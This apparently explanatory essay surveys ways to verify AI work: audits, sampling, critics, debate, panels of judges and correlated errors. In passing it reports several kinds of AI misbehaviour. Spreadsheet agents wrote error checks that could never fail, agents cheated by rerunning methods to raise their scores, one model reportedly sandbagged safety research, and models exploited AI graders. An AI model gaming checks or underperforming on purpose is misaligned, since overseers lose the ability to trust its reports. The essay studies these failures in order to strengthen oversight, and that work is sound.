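Poeltl and colleagues report no human scores for comparison, and Panko's figures suggest that people would make plenty of mistakes too. The kinds of mistakes matter more to someone checking the work. Among the Claude and GPT agents, 85% of the incorrect spreadsheets came from misread instructions or poor professional judgement. For example, one agent paid employees a full month's salary twice a month. Recomputing such a spreadsheet gives the same wrong answer because the formulas correctly carry out the wrong plan, so somebody has to compare the plan with the request.

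The agents' own error checks offered little protection. In one task, Astra forecast each figure as the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those five values. An average always does, so this check could never fail. In another task, an agent built a master indicator that showed "OK" unless a check displayed "FAIL". A check that had crashed displayed an error code instead, so the indicator still showed "OK". A reader can test checks like these by typing an absurd value into the spreadsheet and seeing whether the check's result changes.

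### Co-audit tools

*Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) introduced its title as a name for tools that help a person double-check AI output. The paper lists leaving out important information among the mistakes to look for. One of its techniques translates the system's code back into short, plain sentences. Suppose a user asks for average monthly sales, and the tool describes the resulting code as "Column sales divided by 12". If the sales column already contains monthly figures, the user will see the mistake without reading any code and can correct the sentence to get new code.

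Another tool, ColDeco, splits a complicated formula into intermediate columns and groups the rows that the formula handles in the same way. In one example, where the formula builds initials from first, middle and last names, ColDeco puts the rows that produce initials in one group and those that produce a missing value in another. The user can then look at a row or two from each group instead of thousands. This is an efficient way to find a formula that fails on unusual inputs, but the grouping doesn't reveal an error that affects every row in the same way.

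Gordon and colleagues also advise against relying on a language model to audit itself. In 2023, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had cited were real. It replied that they were, but they were invented, and a judge fined the lawyer for submitting them.

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, tested whether people check an AI agent's work better during the task than after it. Their Excel agent, Pista, pauses after each important step, shows the formula and the cells it uses, and lets the user correct that step alone. Sixteen people each did one task with Pista and one with an agent that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. When using Pista, they noticed slightly more problems, an average of 2.12 compared with 1.75, and explained the agent's work in more detail. But they completed about the same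 share of the work correctly, 53% compared with 50%.

They also trusted Pista more, and one participant felt less need to check thoroughly as a result. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a real improvement in accuracy. Still, a tool that raises confidence more than accuracy can leave people worse off. Developers of co-audit tools should therefore measure how many planted errors users find, as well as how users feel about the result.

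### How many items to check

Spot checks take less effort than following every step, and their chance of finding an error can be calculated. Suppose an AI system has read a million census forms and 1% of its entries are wrong. A clerk compares 299 randomly chosen entries with the original forms. The chance that all 299 are correct is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%, so the clerk has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The number of forms hardly matters, so 299 checks would work equally well for 100 million forms with the same error rate.

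The number of errors matters a great deal:

| Wrong entries among a million | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 |
| 10,000 | 299 |
| 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 100 | About 29,500 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

If someone has planted a single false entry among a million, checking 299 entries at random has a 0.03% chance of finding it. If all 299 are correct, the error rate is probably below 1%, but nearly 10,000 entries could still be wrong. A sample of this size may be good enough for estimating a district's population, but it is very unlikely to find one back door in a million lines of code.

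The calculation also assumes that the clerk recognises every error. A clerk who noticed only 60% of errors, like the spreadsheet inspectors, would need 498 checks instead of 299. The clerk must also draw the sample at random, and only after the system has delivered its work, as with Freivalds's matrix check.

### Checking a voting computer by hand

Election officials have developed the most complete method for checking an opaque computer with a small sample. It starts from *software independence*, an idea from Ronald Rivest and John Wack. A voting system is software-independent if an unnoticed error or change in its software cannot alter the outcome without leaving evidence that people could detect. A touchscreen machine that keeps no paper record fails this test. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) notes that voters using such a machine can be no more confident in the outcome than in the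 software. Hand-marked paper ballots pass the test because people can count them without the computer.

A full hand count would settle the matter, but it is slow. A *risk-limiting audit* counts only as many ballots as it needs. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit will stop before a full hand count when the reported winner actually lost. Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, give a version with a 10% limit that needs only a pocket calculator. Suppose the computer reports that a candidate won 60% of the vote:

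1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random. If it is for the reported winner, multiply the score by 1.18. If it is for someone else, multiply it by 0.82.
3. Stop and confirm the result if the score rises above 9.9. If it falls below 0.011, count every ballot by hand. Otherwise, draw again.

If the candidate had only half the votes, a ballot would be equally likely to multiply the score by 1.18 or by 0.82. These multipliers average exactly 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most about one chance in ten of ever reaching $9.90. If the candidate had less than half the votes, the chance would be even smaller. This limit holds whether a bug, a broken scanner or a hacker caused the wrong result.

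An audit must check about 120 ballots on average to confirm a win with a true 60% share of the vote, 480 with a 55% share and 3,860 with a 52% share. As with the census forms, the size of the electorate barely matters. Barack Obama won 61.1% of the 13.7 million ballots cast in California in the 2008 presidential election, and an audit could have confirmed his win with about 97 ballots.

If the computer also reports how it read each ballot, auditors can compare individual readings with the paper. Suppose a candidate wins by 4,000 votes to 3,500, with 10,000 ballots cast. The audit can stop after 96 ballots if all of them match. A ballot that the computer counted for the winner but the voter marked for the loser adds 140 ballots to the required sample.

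Even with software independence, the search can take a lot of work, as *SOBA* (2011) points out. Georgia's 2022 audit checked whole batches, so it had to count more than 231,000 ballot cards. According to Stark (2023), a method that checks single cards would have needed about 1,300. Records that let people check one item at a time can therefore greatly reduce the work.

Texas began its first risk-limiting audit in November 2026, after a Senate race that James Talarico won by 12 percentage points. Officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice in public to start the random selection, so nobody could know in advance which ballots they would examine. *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) quotes two critics. One objected that the audit examines only a fraction of the votes, but at a 12-point margin, Lindeman and Stark's method would need only a few hundred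 ballots on average. She also wanted checks on voters' citizenship, which no count of ballots can provide. The other demanded records of who had handled the ballots.

An election audit is only as reliable as the paper records it checks. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) notes that a paper system provides no convincing evidence unless officials ensure that the paper trail is complete and intact. Lindeman and Stark warn that an audit "might be mere theater" without evidence that the trail is intact.

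The same method works for some AI outputs. Suppose a system reads 200,000 letters from patients and reports that 58% complain about waiting times. A manager who wants to check that it is more than half can treat the letters as ballots. Staff would have to read fewer than 200 on average, using a written rule for what counts as a complaint. The hospital needs to keep the original letters where the system cannot alter them, or the check is no longer independent of the software. The claim also needs enough of a margin that a few misread letters wouldn't change the result. The method is therefore unsuitable for finding reports of a dangerous doctor, since the only report could be in a single misread letter.

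### Summaries that leave things out

An average leaves out almost everything, but its formula determines in advance what is left out. For example, a price index can't omit petrol just because petrol is expensive that month. An AI model summarising 400 incident reports selects what to include as it goes, so its summary could omit the only fatal overdose even if every sentence in it is true.

Readers can check a sentence in a summary by finding the passage that supports it, but to check for omissions they have to search everything the summary was based on, which is the work it was supposed to save. A tool that links each sentence to its source therefore helps readers find false statements but not omissions.

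AI summaries often leave out important information. In 2024, Yekyung Kim and colleagues had readers examine AI-written summaries of 26 recent novels. The best model at the time got about 90% of its statements right, but readers noticed missing events and characters, and too much emphasis on the end of the book. In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 AI-written summaries with the original scientific texts. Models often dropped the limits on a finding, for example by changing "was effective in this study" to "is effective". They were nearly five times as likely as human summarisers to make such broad claims. Newer models may do better, but a reader still cannot tell from a summary which qualifications are missing.

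Long material often goes through several layers of summarising. In 2021, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise short passages of a book, then to summarise those summaries, and so on until one remained. People could judge each step without reading the whole book. The results matched the quality of human-written summaries for about 5% of books. A model summarising chapter 3 may leave out a locked drawer that matters in chapter 30, because it hasn't processed that chapter yet. Each extra layer also adds a chance of losing something. If each layer has a 90% chance of keeping an important detail, the detail has a 73% chance of surviving three layers and a 59% chance of surviving five.

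AI agents face the same problem with their own records. During long tasks, a coding agent's history grows too long for the model to process at once, so the software replaces older parts with a summary. OpenAI acknowledged at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that each round of summarizing could lose details, such as why a fix had failed. Astra can instead keep notes as it works and search the original messages for anything the notes lack. Human readers also need both a short version to read and an original they can search.

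Layers of summaries can also reveal patterns that no single record shows. In 2025, Anthropic described a system that summarises each interaction with a computer-using agent, then summarises those summaries to find patterns of misuse. One click on an advertisement looks harmless, but thousands from the same operation suggest fraud. The method works well for harm that recurs, and less well for a single serious act that the first summary describes blandly.

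A summary is safer to rely on when people decide more of its content in advance. The hospital could require the system to assign each of the 400 incident reports to exactly one category, which might give 231 falls, 120 medication errors and 49 others. A short program can then confirm that every report number appears once and that the category totals add up to 400. The hospital could also require a separate entry for every report that records a death or serious injury, and run a word search on the originals to look for any that are missing. Staff can read a random sample of the rest, and a second model can look for omissions, though its judgement needs checking too.

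### A short test

These questions help to decide whether a condensed view is a trusted path from the raw material to the reader:

1. **Could two situations that require different decisions look the same in this view?** If so, the reader needs another figure, a chart or the underlying records.
2. **Who decided what to include, and when?** A rule that somebody wrote down before seeing the data is safer than a choice the producer made along the way.
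3. **Does a count confirm that everything arrived?** The records that went in should match the records that the view accounts for.
4. **Can someone else redo the work from originals that the producer cannot alter?** For a spreadsheet, this includes comparing its plan with the request.
5. **How many faults would it take to do harm?** If it takes many, a random sample can give good evidence. If one is enough, the check has to cover every item.

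The consumer price index does well on all five when people use it to adjust pensions. An ordinary AI summary of the incident reports fails most of them, but a manager can still use it to decide where to start reading. To conclude from it that no patient was seriously harmed, the manager also needs the separate list of deaths and injuries, and a search of all 400 reports for cases missing from that list.

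## Using AI critics and judges where nothing can be proved

A person can find out whether any of 400 incident reports records a death by reading them, but many questions can't be settled by checking records. Suppose the hospital asks an AI system whether to close the smaller of its two emergency departments at night. The system returns a 300-page plan that recommends closure and concludes that patients will be just as safe. No program can check this conclusion, because it depends on forecasts, conflicting medical studies and how much risk people will accept to save money. Business strategies, legal arguments and research proposals are difficult to check for the same kinds of reasons.

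The simplest substitute for proof is a score from an AI judge, but an 8 out of 10 gives the hospital's manager nothing to check. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that when models grade or debate each other, the result reflects the models' own states rather than whether the answer is true. AI judges also tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers they wrote themselves, and a capable model can exploit these biases. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. It is safer to have models reduce the question to something small enough for a person to judge.

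### Critics that point to a flaw

A critic model reads the whole plan and its sources and lists specific flaws with the evidence for each. For example, the plan assumes on page 212 that four ambulances are available for transfers, but the night rota lists only two. The manager doesn't have to trust the critic, because comparing the two documents takes five minutes and would show whether the objection is false.

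A confirmed flaw counts against the plan, no matter who found it. A critic's failure to find flaws is reassuring only if the critic has a good record of finding flaws of the relevant kind. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in written summaries when they could read a model's critiques. They also found signs that models could recognise some poor answers without stating what was wrong with them, which would leave people with no specific flaw to check.

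Computer code is the best-studied case. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT on programs with bugs that people had inserted. For naturally occurring errors in ChatGPT's code, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it made fewer false reports than the critic alone and caught about as many bugs.

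False alarms matter because people have limited patience. If a critic raises 60 objections that each take 10 minutes to check, the manager needs ten hours. If only six objections are real, the manager may well give up before finding all six. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it had accepted some missed bugs in its automatic code reviewer in exchange for fewer false alarms. Programmers at the company changed their code in response to about half of the reviewer's comments. This suggests that the comments were useful, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed, which matters most for the many code changes that only AI agents review.

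### Splitting the question into parts

Nobody at the hospital can judge all 300 pages, but different people can judge different parts. The claim that patients will be just as safe depends on how many people come at night, how much longer their journeys will take, how much harm a delay does and whether the larger department has room. A clerk can check the number of patients against the admissions log, an ambulance dispatcher can judge the journey times, and a stroke specialist can judge the harm from a delay.

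Each part needs a question that its judge can answer without reading the rest. Someone must also check that the parts together support the conclusion, and this is where the method is weakest. Suppose the sections on emergency calls and on transfers between the hospitals each rely on both night ambulances. Each section's judge would approve it, although the ambulances cannot do both jobs at once. An AI system that chose how to split the question could hide a conflict like this by sending the two halves to different judges. The hospital should therefore write its own list of shared resources, such as ambulances, beds and night staff, and have someone add up the demands on each.

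### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two models to argue for opposite answers, with a person deciding which one wins. Each model gains only when the other loses, so the training encourages each to expose the other's mistakes.

Suppose the debate is about whether stroke patients from the smaller hospital's district would still reach a scanner within 60 minutes of calling for help. The model defending the plan gives average times of 12 minutes for the ambulance to arrive, 15 for the crew to spend with the patient, 24 for the drive and 8 from arrival at the hospital to the scan, a total of 59 minutes. Its opponent disputes only the drive time. The defender replies that 24 minutes is the average of 310 night journeys in the ambulance log. The opponent answers that 190 of those journeys started close to the larger hospital, and that the 120 from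 the smaller hospital's district took 36 minutes on average.

The judge now has to settle only one point and can do so by filtering the log by district. If the opponent is right, the total is 71 minutes and the claim fails. The judge provisionally accepts the other three figures without examining them, because an opponent trying to win would have attacked any that were easier to refute.

A debate can cover a very large argument because the debaters dispute one point at a time. If every claim rests on ten others, an argument four levels deep has 10,000 basic steps, but the debate follows a single branch and the judge checks only the step at its end. Irving and his colleagues showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can check only simple steps could settle any problem in the class PSPACE. PSPACE contains NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, and computer scientists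 believe PSPACE is much larger.

Real debaters are far from perfect, but experiments have been somewhat encouraging. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories they had not read. Two models that had read the story argued for different answers, and software confirmed their quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. AI judges did so 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help.

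Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks in the same year. Judges consistently did better with debate than with a single model that might be arguing for the wrong answer. Debate also clearly improved on the judge answering alone when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not, but results were mixed for tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate may therefore help the hospital most when the decisive fact is buried in an ambulance log, and less when the reasoning is difficult.

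### Flaws that neither side can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano encountered what they called the *obfuscated arguments problem* in debates between people about physics problems. A dishonest debater can make an argument so long that nobody can find the mistake in it, so the honest debater loses despite knowing that the conclusion is false.

For example, suppose a debate is about a number several hundred digits long that is the product of two different primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, so some smaller number must divide it, but nobody knows a quick way to find that divisor. The dishonest debater claims that no divisor exists, splits the possible divisors up to the number's square root into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains none. Nine of these statements are true and one is false. The honest debater can only guess which one to dispute, and has a one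 in ten chance of being right. If the dishonest debater splits the disputed range into ten again, the chance of still disputing a false statement is one in 100, and after three rounds it is one in 1,000. The debate almost always ends with the judge checking a true statement and ruling for the dishonest side.

Here the honest debater could show the judge the quick test instead. But a person's reasons for doubting a strategy often come from experience that does not break down into simple steps. Judges cannot accept the objection that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about any sound argument.

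An ordinary plan can have this problem even if nobody is dishonest. If a forecast multiplies 30 factors and each is 2% too high, the result is 81% too high, but no single factor is wrong enough for a critic to win an argument about it.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a solution called *prover-estimator debate*. One model, the prover, splits its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true, instead of having to choose a part to attack. The prover then picks one estimate and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part.

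In a simplified version of the example, the estimator gives each of the ten statements a 90% chance of being true. The prover has not located the divisor either, so it cannot reliably show that any estimate is wrong. If the judge treats the statements as independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The judge therefore rejects the prover's claim, and the honest side wins without having to find the flaw.

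Brown-Cohen and his colleagues proved that an honest debater can win in this way with about as much computation as its opponent if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the estimates do not change the conclusion. Suppose the prover had split its claim into 1,000 parts. If each part were 99.9% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true would be about 37%, but if each part were certain, it would be 100%. The verdict would depend on differences of a tenth of a percentage point, which no debater can estimate reliably. The guarantee therefore suits conclusions with several separate lines of support better than long arguments in which every step has to be true. The theorem also assumes idealised debaters, and a person who misjudges the last step can still give the wrong verdict.

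### How well models judge research proposals

Researchers have begun to measure AI judgement in fields where nobody can look up the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

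The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal in an estimated 77% of pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model's result is barely better than chance. In November, Sarah Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two other newer models had scored near chance in a rerun and Astra had scored below it.

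Some of the causes look fixable. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals had answered the same question. Showing models examples of the researchers' preferences did not reliably help, because the models often learned from them which techniques particular researchers liked.

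The experts themselves found the task difficult. Across all judgements, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time before discussion, and discussion did not raise that figure. Among judgements they felt strongly confident about, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after it. Discussion seems to have helped them recognise which of their opinions were well founded. Misreading a proposal caused 17% of disagreements, while 23% came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and 21% from different views of what makes research valuable.

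In *TASTE*, the researchers spent about 10 minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web. A commenter on the online announcement objected to these limits, and both the people and the models might do better with more time. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have produced better research.

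### Where results can be measured

Models do much better when a measurement decides whether their work has succeeded. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that tried to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception, agreeing with users' mistakes and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score.

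A separate program scored each method on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean, which rewards improvement on every benchmark. If a method closed 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 4% on another, the ordinary average would be 34%, but the geometric mean would be √(0.64 × 0.04), or 16%. The agents never saw the test questions. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents did not know about.

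For comparison, 28 experienced researchers contributed ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

Even here, the agents' success depended on what the researchers measured. A method was supposed to preserve the model's general abilities, but the check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten reported methods passed, even though scores for following instructions fell with every one, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. If falls and rises were equally likely, the chance of ten falls out of ten would be about one in a thousand, so the loss is probably real. The researchers also caught cheating in 39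 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found a similar strength on eight open-ended AI research tasks with measurable results. Claude Opus 5.5 chose the experiments while another model carried them out, and it was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempts. The plausible range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times.

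Research in political science suggests that a model's performance on a task depends partly on how much people agree about what makes the work good, not only on whether it can be measured. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' research ideas with the published work of the political scientist Jim Snyder. According to a Chinese news report, *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), Astra's study designs won 93% of blind comparisons, but none of OpenAI's models won more than half when the comparison was about which questions deserved study. Only Claude Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder at choosing questions. No program can score a study design as it can score a benchmark, but textbooks explain what makes a design sound, while people agree much less about what makes a question worth asking.

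Models can also judge better after learning from known results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) took pairs of ideas from published papers that had tested both, and asked which had performed better. On ideas about language processing, a model trained on 6,000 such pairs chose correctly 64.4% of the time, while human experts scored 48.9%, no better than guessing. Models without this training also did no better than chance on the full test. Such training requires thousands of settled cases, which don't exist for decisions such as closing an emergency department.

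### Training specialised overseers

Some researchers propose using this kind of training to build *oversight assistants*, models that are better than any person at helping people examine other models, though they need not be brilliant in general. Many oversight tasks require a long search but produce a result that is easy to check. For example, an assistant might try millions of prompts to find one that makes a chatbot give dangerous medical advice. A person or a simple judge can then read the reply and confirm that it is dangerous. Each confirmed case also provides training data.

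Dami Choi and colleagues demonstrated a version of this in 2024 by training a model to describe which inputs activate a given part of a neural network. They scored each description by how well it predicted that part's activity. After training, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote better descriptions than the much larger GPT-4. Anthropic already bases monitors on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, but Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

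Supporters would judge an assistant by whether its users can correctly answer questions about the examined system. This is a better measure than whether they found it helpful, but someone still has to know the right answers. The approach is weakest for faults that are hard to confirm even after the assistant finds them, such as a model doing safety research slightly worse than it could. Developers who train a model to avoid the assistant's objections may teach it to produce faults the assistant misses. Using the assistant only for occasional audits teaches the model less about evading it, but also improves the model less.

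### Can people delegate judgements they cannot make?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects to the whole approach. He argues that if people lack the expertise to answer the smaller questions or assess the arguments, a procedure built on their answers will fail. They may not realise that they are judging badly, and nothing in the procedure reveals this. They also cannot tell whether the AI system is asking the right questions. Hiring an expert does not solve the problem, because a manager who cannot recognise good statistics also cannot recognise a good statistician, or a good adviser on choosing one.

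Wentworth uses portable air conditioners as an everyday example. A single-hose unit blows some of the room's air outside, so warm outdoor air leaks in to replace it. Buyers feel cold air coming from the machine and leave good reviews, and few notice how much cooling they are losing. People who don't already know about the flaw tend not to look for it, even though it is simple and publicly known.

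His opponents reply that judging is often much easier than doing. A manager who couldn't have written the closure plan can still check its ambulances against the rota. A critic could explain the air conditioner's flaw in two sentences, and a buyer could confirm it by feeling for a draught under the door. This argument holds when somebody can state the flaw in a form people can check. It holds less well for research, where the experts in Baig's study barely agreed with one another and those in the 2025 prediction study did no better than guessing.

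Another reply is to test the rule used to judge arguments instead of each argument. In this proposal, AI systems write arguments as networks of small steps, and a short rule scores how convincing each network is, partly by predicting how people would answer general questions about the steps. Other AI systems then look for high-scoring arguments for opposite conclusions. If they find them, the rule is unreliable and people discard it.

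For example, a rule might accept any argument if every step cites a published study. The hospital could easily obtain one such argument that closing departments at night is safe and another that it is dangerous, so the rule fails. A stricter rule might require the argument to include every study that meets conditions written in advance, which makes it much harder to argue for both conclusions.

Wentworth answers that avoiding contradictions is not enough to reach the truth. A rule that always favoured closure would never support opposite conclusions, but it would still be useless. Supporters accept this and suggest further restrictions. Rules should be too short to list favoured conclusions and should not reveal to the scorer what an argument is about. Separately produced rules should also agree with each other and with facts people can test. Wentworth doubts that people who don't understand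 a subject can choose restrictions that favour the truth. The contradiction test is still worth having because it can expose a bad standard even when nobody knows the right answer, but passing it is only weak evidence that a standard is good.

A more practical reply is that people can rely on a judge more as its record improves. If an AI judge is right in all of 59 randomly chosen cases with known outcomes, its error rate on similar cases is probably below 5%. The hospital could also close the smaller department on two nights a week for three months and compare the results with the judge's forecast. This trial would show changes in journey times and overcrowding, but it would be too short to detect a change in rare deaths.

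A model's good record is less reassuring if the model might behave differently when the stakes are higher or the topic changes. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses evidence that a model silently did worse work on safety research in particular, which tests on other subjects would not have revealed.

An experiment could settle much of the disagreement. Researchers could collect a few hundred proposals in a field the judges do not know well, carry out all of them and keep the results secret. The judges would then choose between proposals, either alone or with critics and debaters, some of them trained to mislead. Those who favour delegation would have to show that assisted judges choose clearly better, and keep doing so as the misleading models become more capable. Wentworth's side would have to show that assistance makes people more confident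 but no more accurate, and that they cannot tell which of their judgements to trust. Baig's finding that confidence after discussion went with greater agreement counts slightly against that last point, although experts can agree and be wrong. The experiment would be expensive because researchers would have to carry out the bad proposals too.

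## Combining layers, measuring them and deciding

A hospital that cannot rely on one AI judge can add more layers, such as a critic from another company, a random check of the source records and a second judge. How much this helps depends on whether the layers miss the same faults. Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.1% of faults (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if half of each layer's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, 5% of faults get past every layer. The other misses hardly ever coincide, so the total stays at about 5%.

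In the second case, the two extra layers only halve the miss rate, and a fourth layer with the same blind spot would leave it at 5%. A much weaker layer that misses 40% of faults but does not share the blind spot would cut the miss rate to about 2%. The best layer to add is therefore often a different kind of check, even if it is less accurate than another copy of an existing one.

### Programs that fail together

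In *N-version programming*, several teams write separate programs for the same task, and a computer takes the majority answer. The reliability claimed for this method depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and they then ran it on a million more.

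Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if programs with the same individual failure rates had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. The students had made similar mistakes in the hard parts of the problem. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from a single problem and did not show that the method never works.

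Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents, varying the agent software, the model and the programming language. The agents wrote 69 programs, of which 48 passed the first 200 tests. These failed together on 429 of a million further tests, compared with 115 expected. Most of the faulty programs shared a mistake in geometry. Some launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many agents calculated the circle through all three, which is not always the smallest circle containing them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle with a radius of 5 is large enough.

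Ron and colleagues then simulated a vote in every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Most of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 tests and accounted for 218 of the 387 average. Voting was less effective against mistakes that programs shared, and the worst groups still failed 419 tests.

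Disagreement between programs is also a useful alarm. Knight and Leveson describe the flap controls of the Airbus A310, in which two programs ran side by side. If their results differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. An organisation can do the same with AI outputs by accepting only those that every layer approves. This will reject more good outputs than a majority vote would, but a wrong output has to get past every layer.

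### Models that make the same mistakes

Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choices would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. A judge can also share mistakes with the model it judges. In Kim and colleagues' study, judges gave weaker models too much credit because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves.

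Shared errors reduce the value of a panel of judges. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel carries about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges based on small open models, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above about five.

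More capable judges were more accurate but less independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding small open models to a panel of frontier models roughly doubled its effective number of judges, but the majority of the mixed panel was right slightly less often (91.5%) than the majority of those three frontier judges (93.3%).

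Unanimous verdicts are also weaker evidence than they seem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families classified how pairs of sentences relate. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while equally accurate independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people often disagree about such sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. The same pattern appears in questions with more definite answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

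At least one of those 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Someone who looked up the law whenever the models disagreed would therefore be wrong on at most 1.6% of the questions, although they could have to look up many of them. With a panel of AI judges, it is likewise safer to have a person check the cases where the judges disagree than to accept the majority's verdict.

Asking one model to try again in a different style adds little reliability. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve mostly small or older models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only 24% when all five came from the same model. Prompts that asked for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. Programs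 were also more likely to fail together on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted values, where a second opinion would be most useful.

AI forecasts have the same weakness, which matters when they inform decisions such as closing an emergency department. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 between people's.

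### Measuring a stack with seeded defects

An organisation can measure how often its layers miss the same defects by planting a set of defects, running every layer on all of them and recording which ones each layer misses. Suppose it plants 200 defects, and layers A and B each miss 20. If their misses were independent, about two defects would get past both layers, so adding B to A would lower the miss rate from 10% to about 1%. If 11 get past both, the miss rate falls only to 5.5%. Those 11 defects are the most useful result of the test, because reading them may reveal what the layers have in common.

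A later layer can easily seem more effective than it is when tested alone. In the example of three layers with a shared blind spot, the second layer catches 90% of all faults but fewer than half of those the first missed. Knight and Leveson suspected a similar effect in their programs, where ordinary testing may have removed the unusual faults and left the common misconceptions. Tests of a later layer should therefore include defects that earlier layers missed.

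Seeded defects also have to resemble real ones. People tend to plant faults they can easily imagine, and these are often easy to catch, so past failures make better test cases. The organisation should keep the defects secret from the producer and replace them regularly, or developers may end up training models to handle those particular cases.

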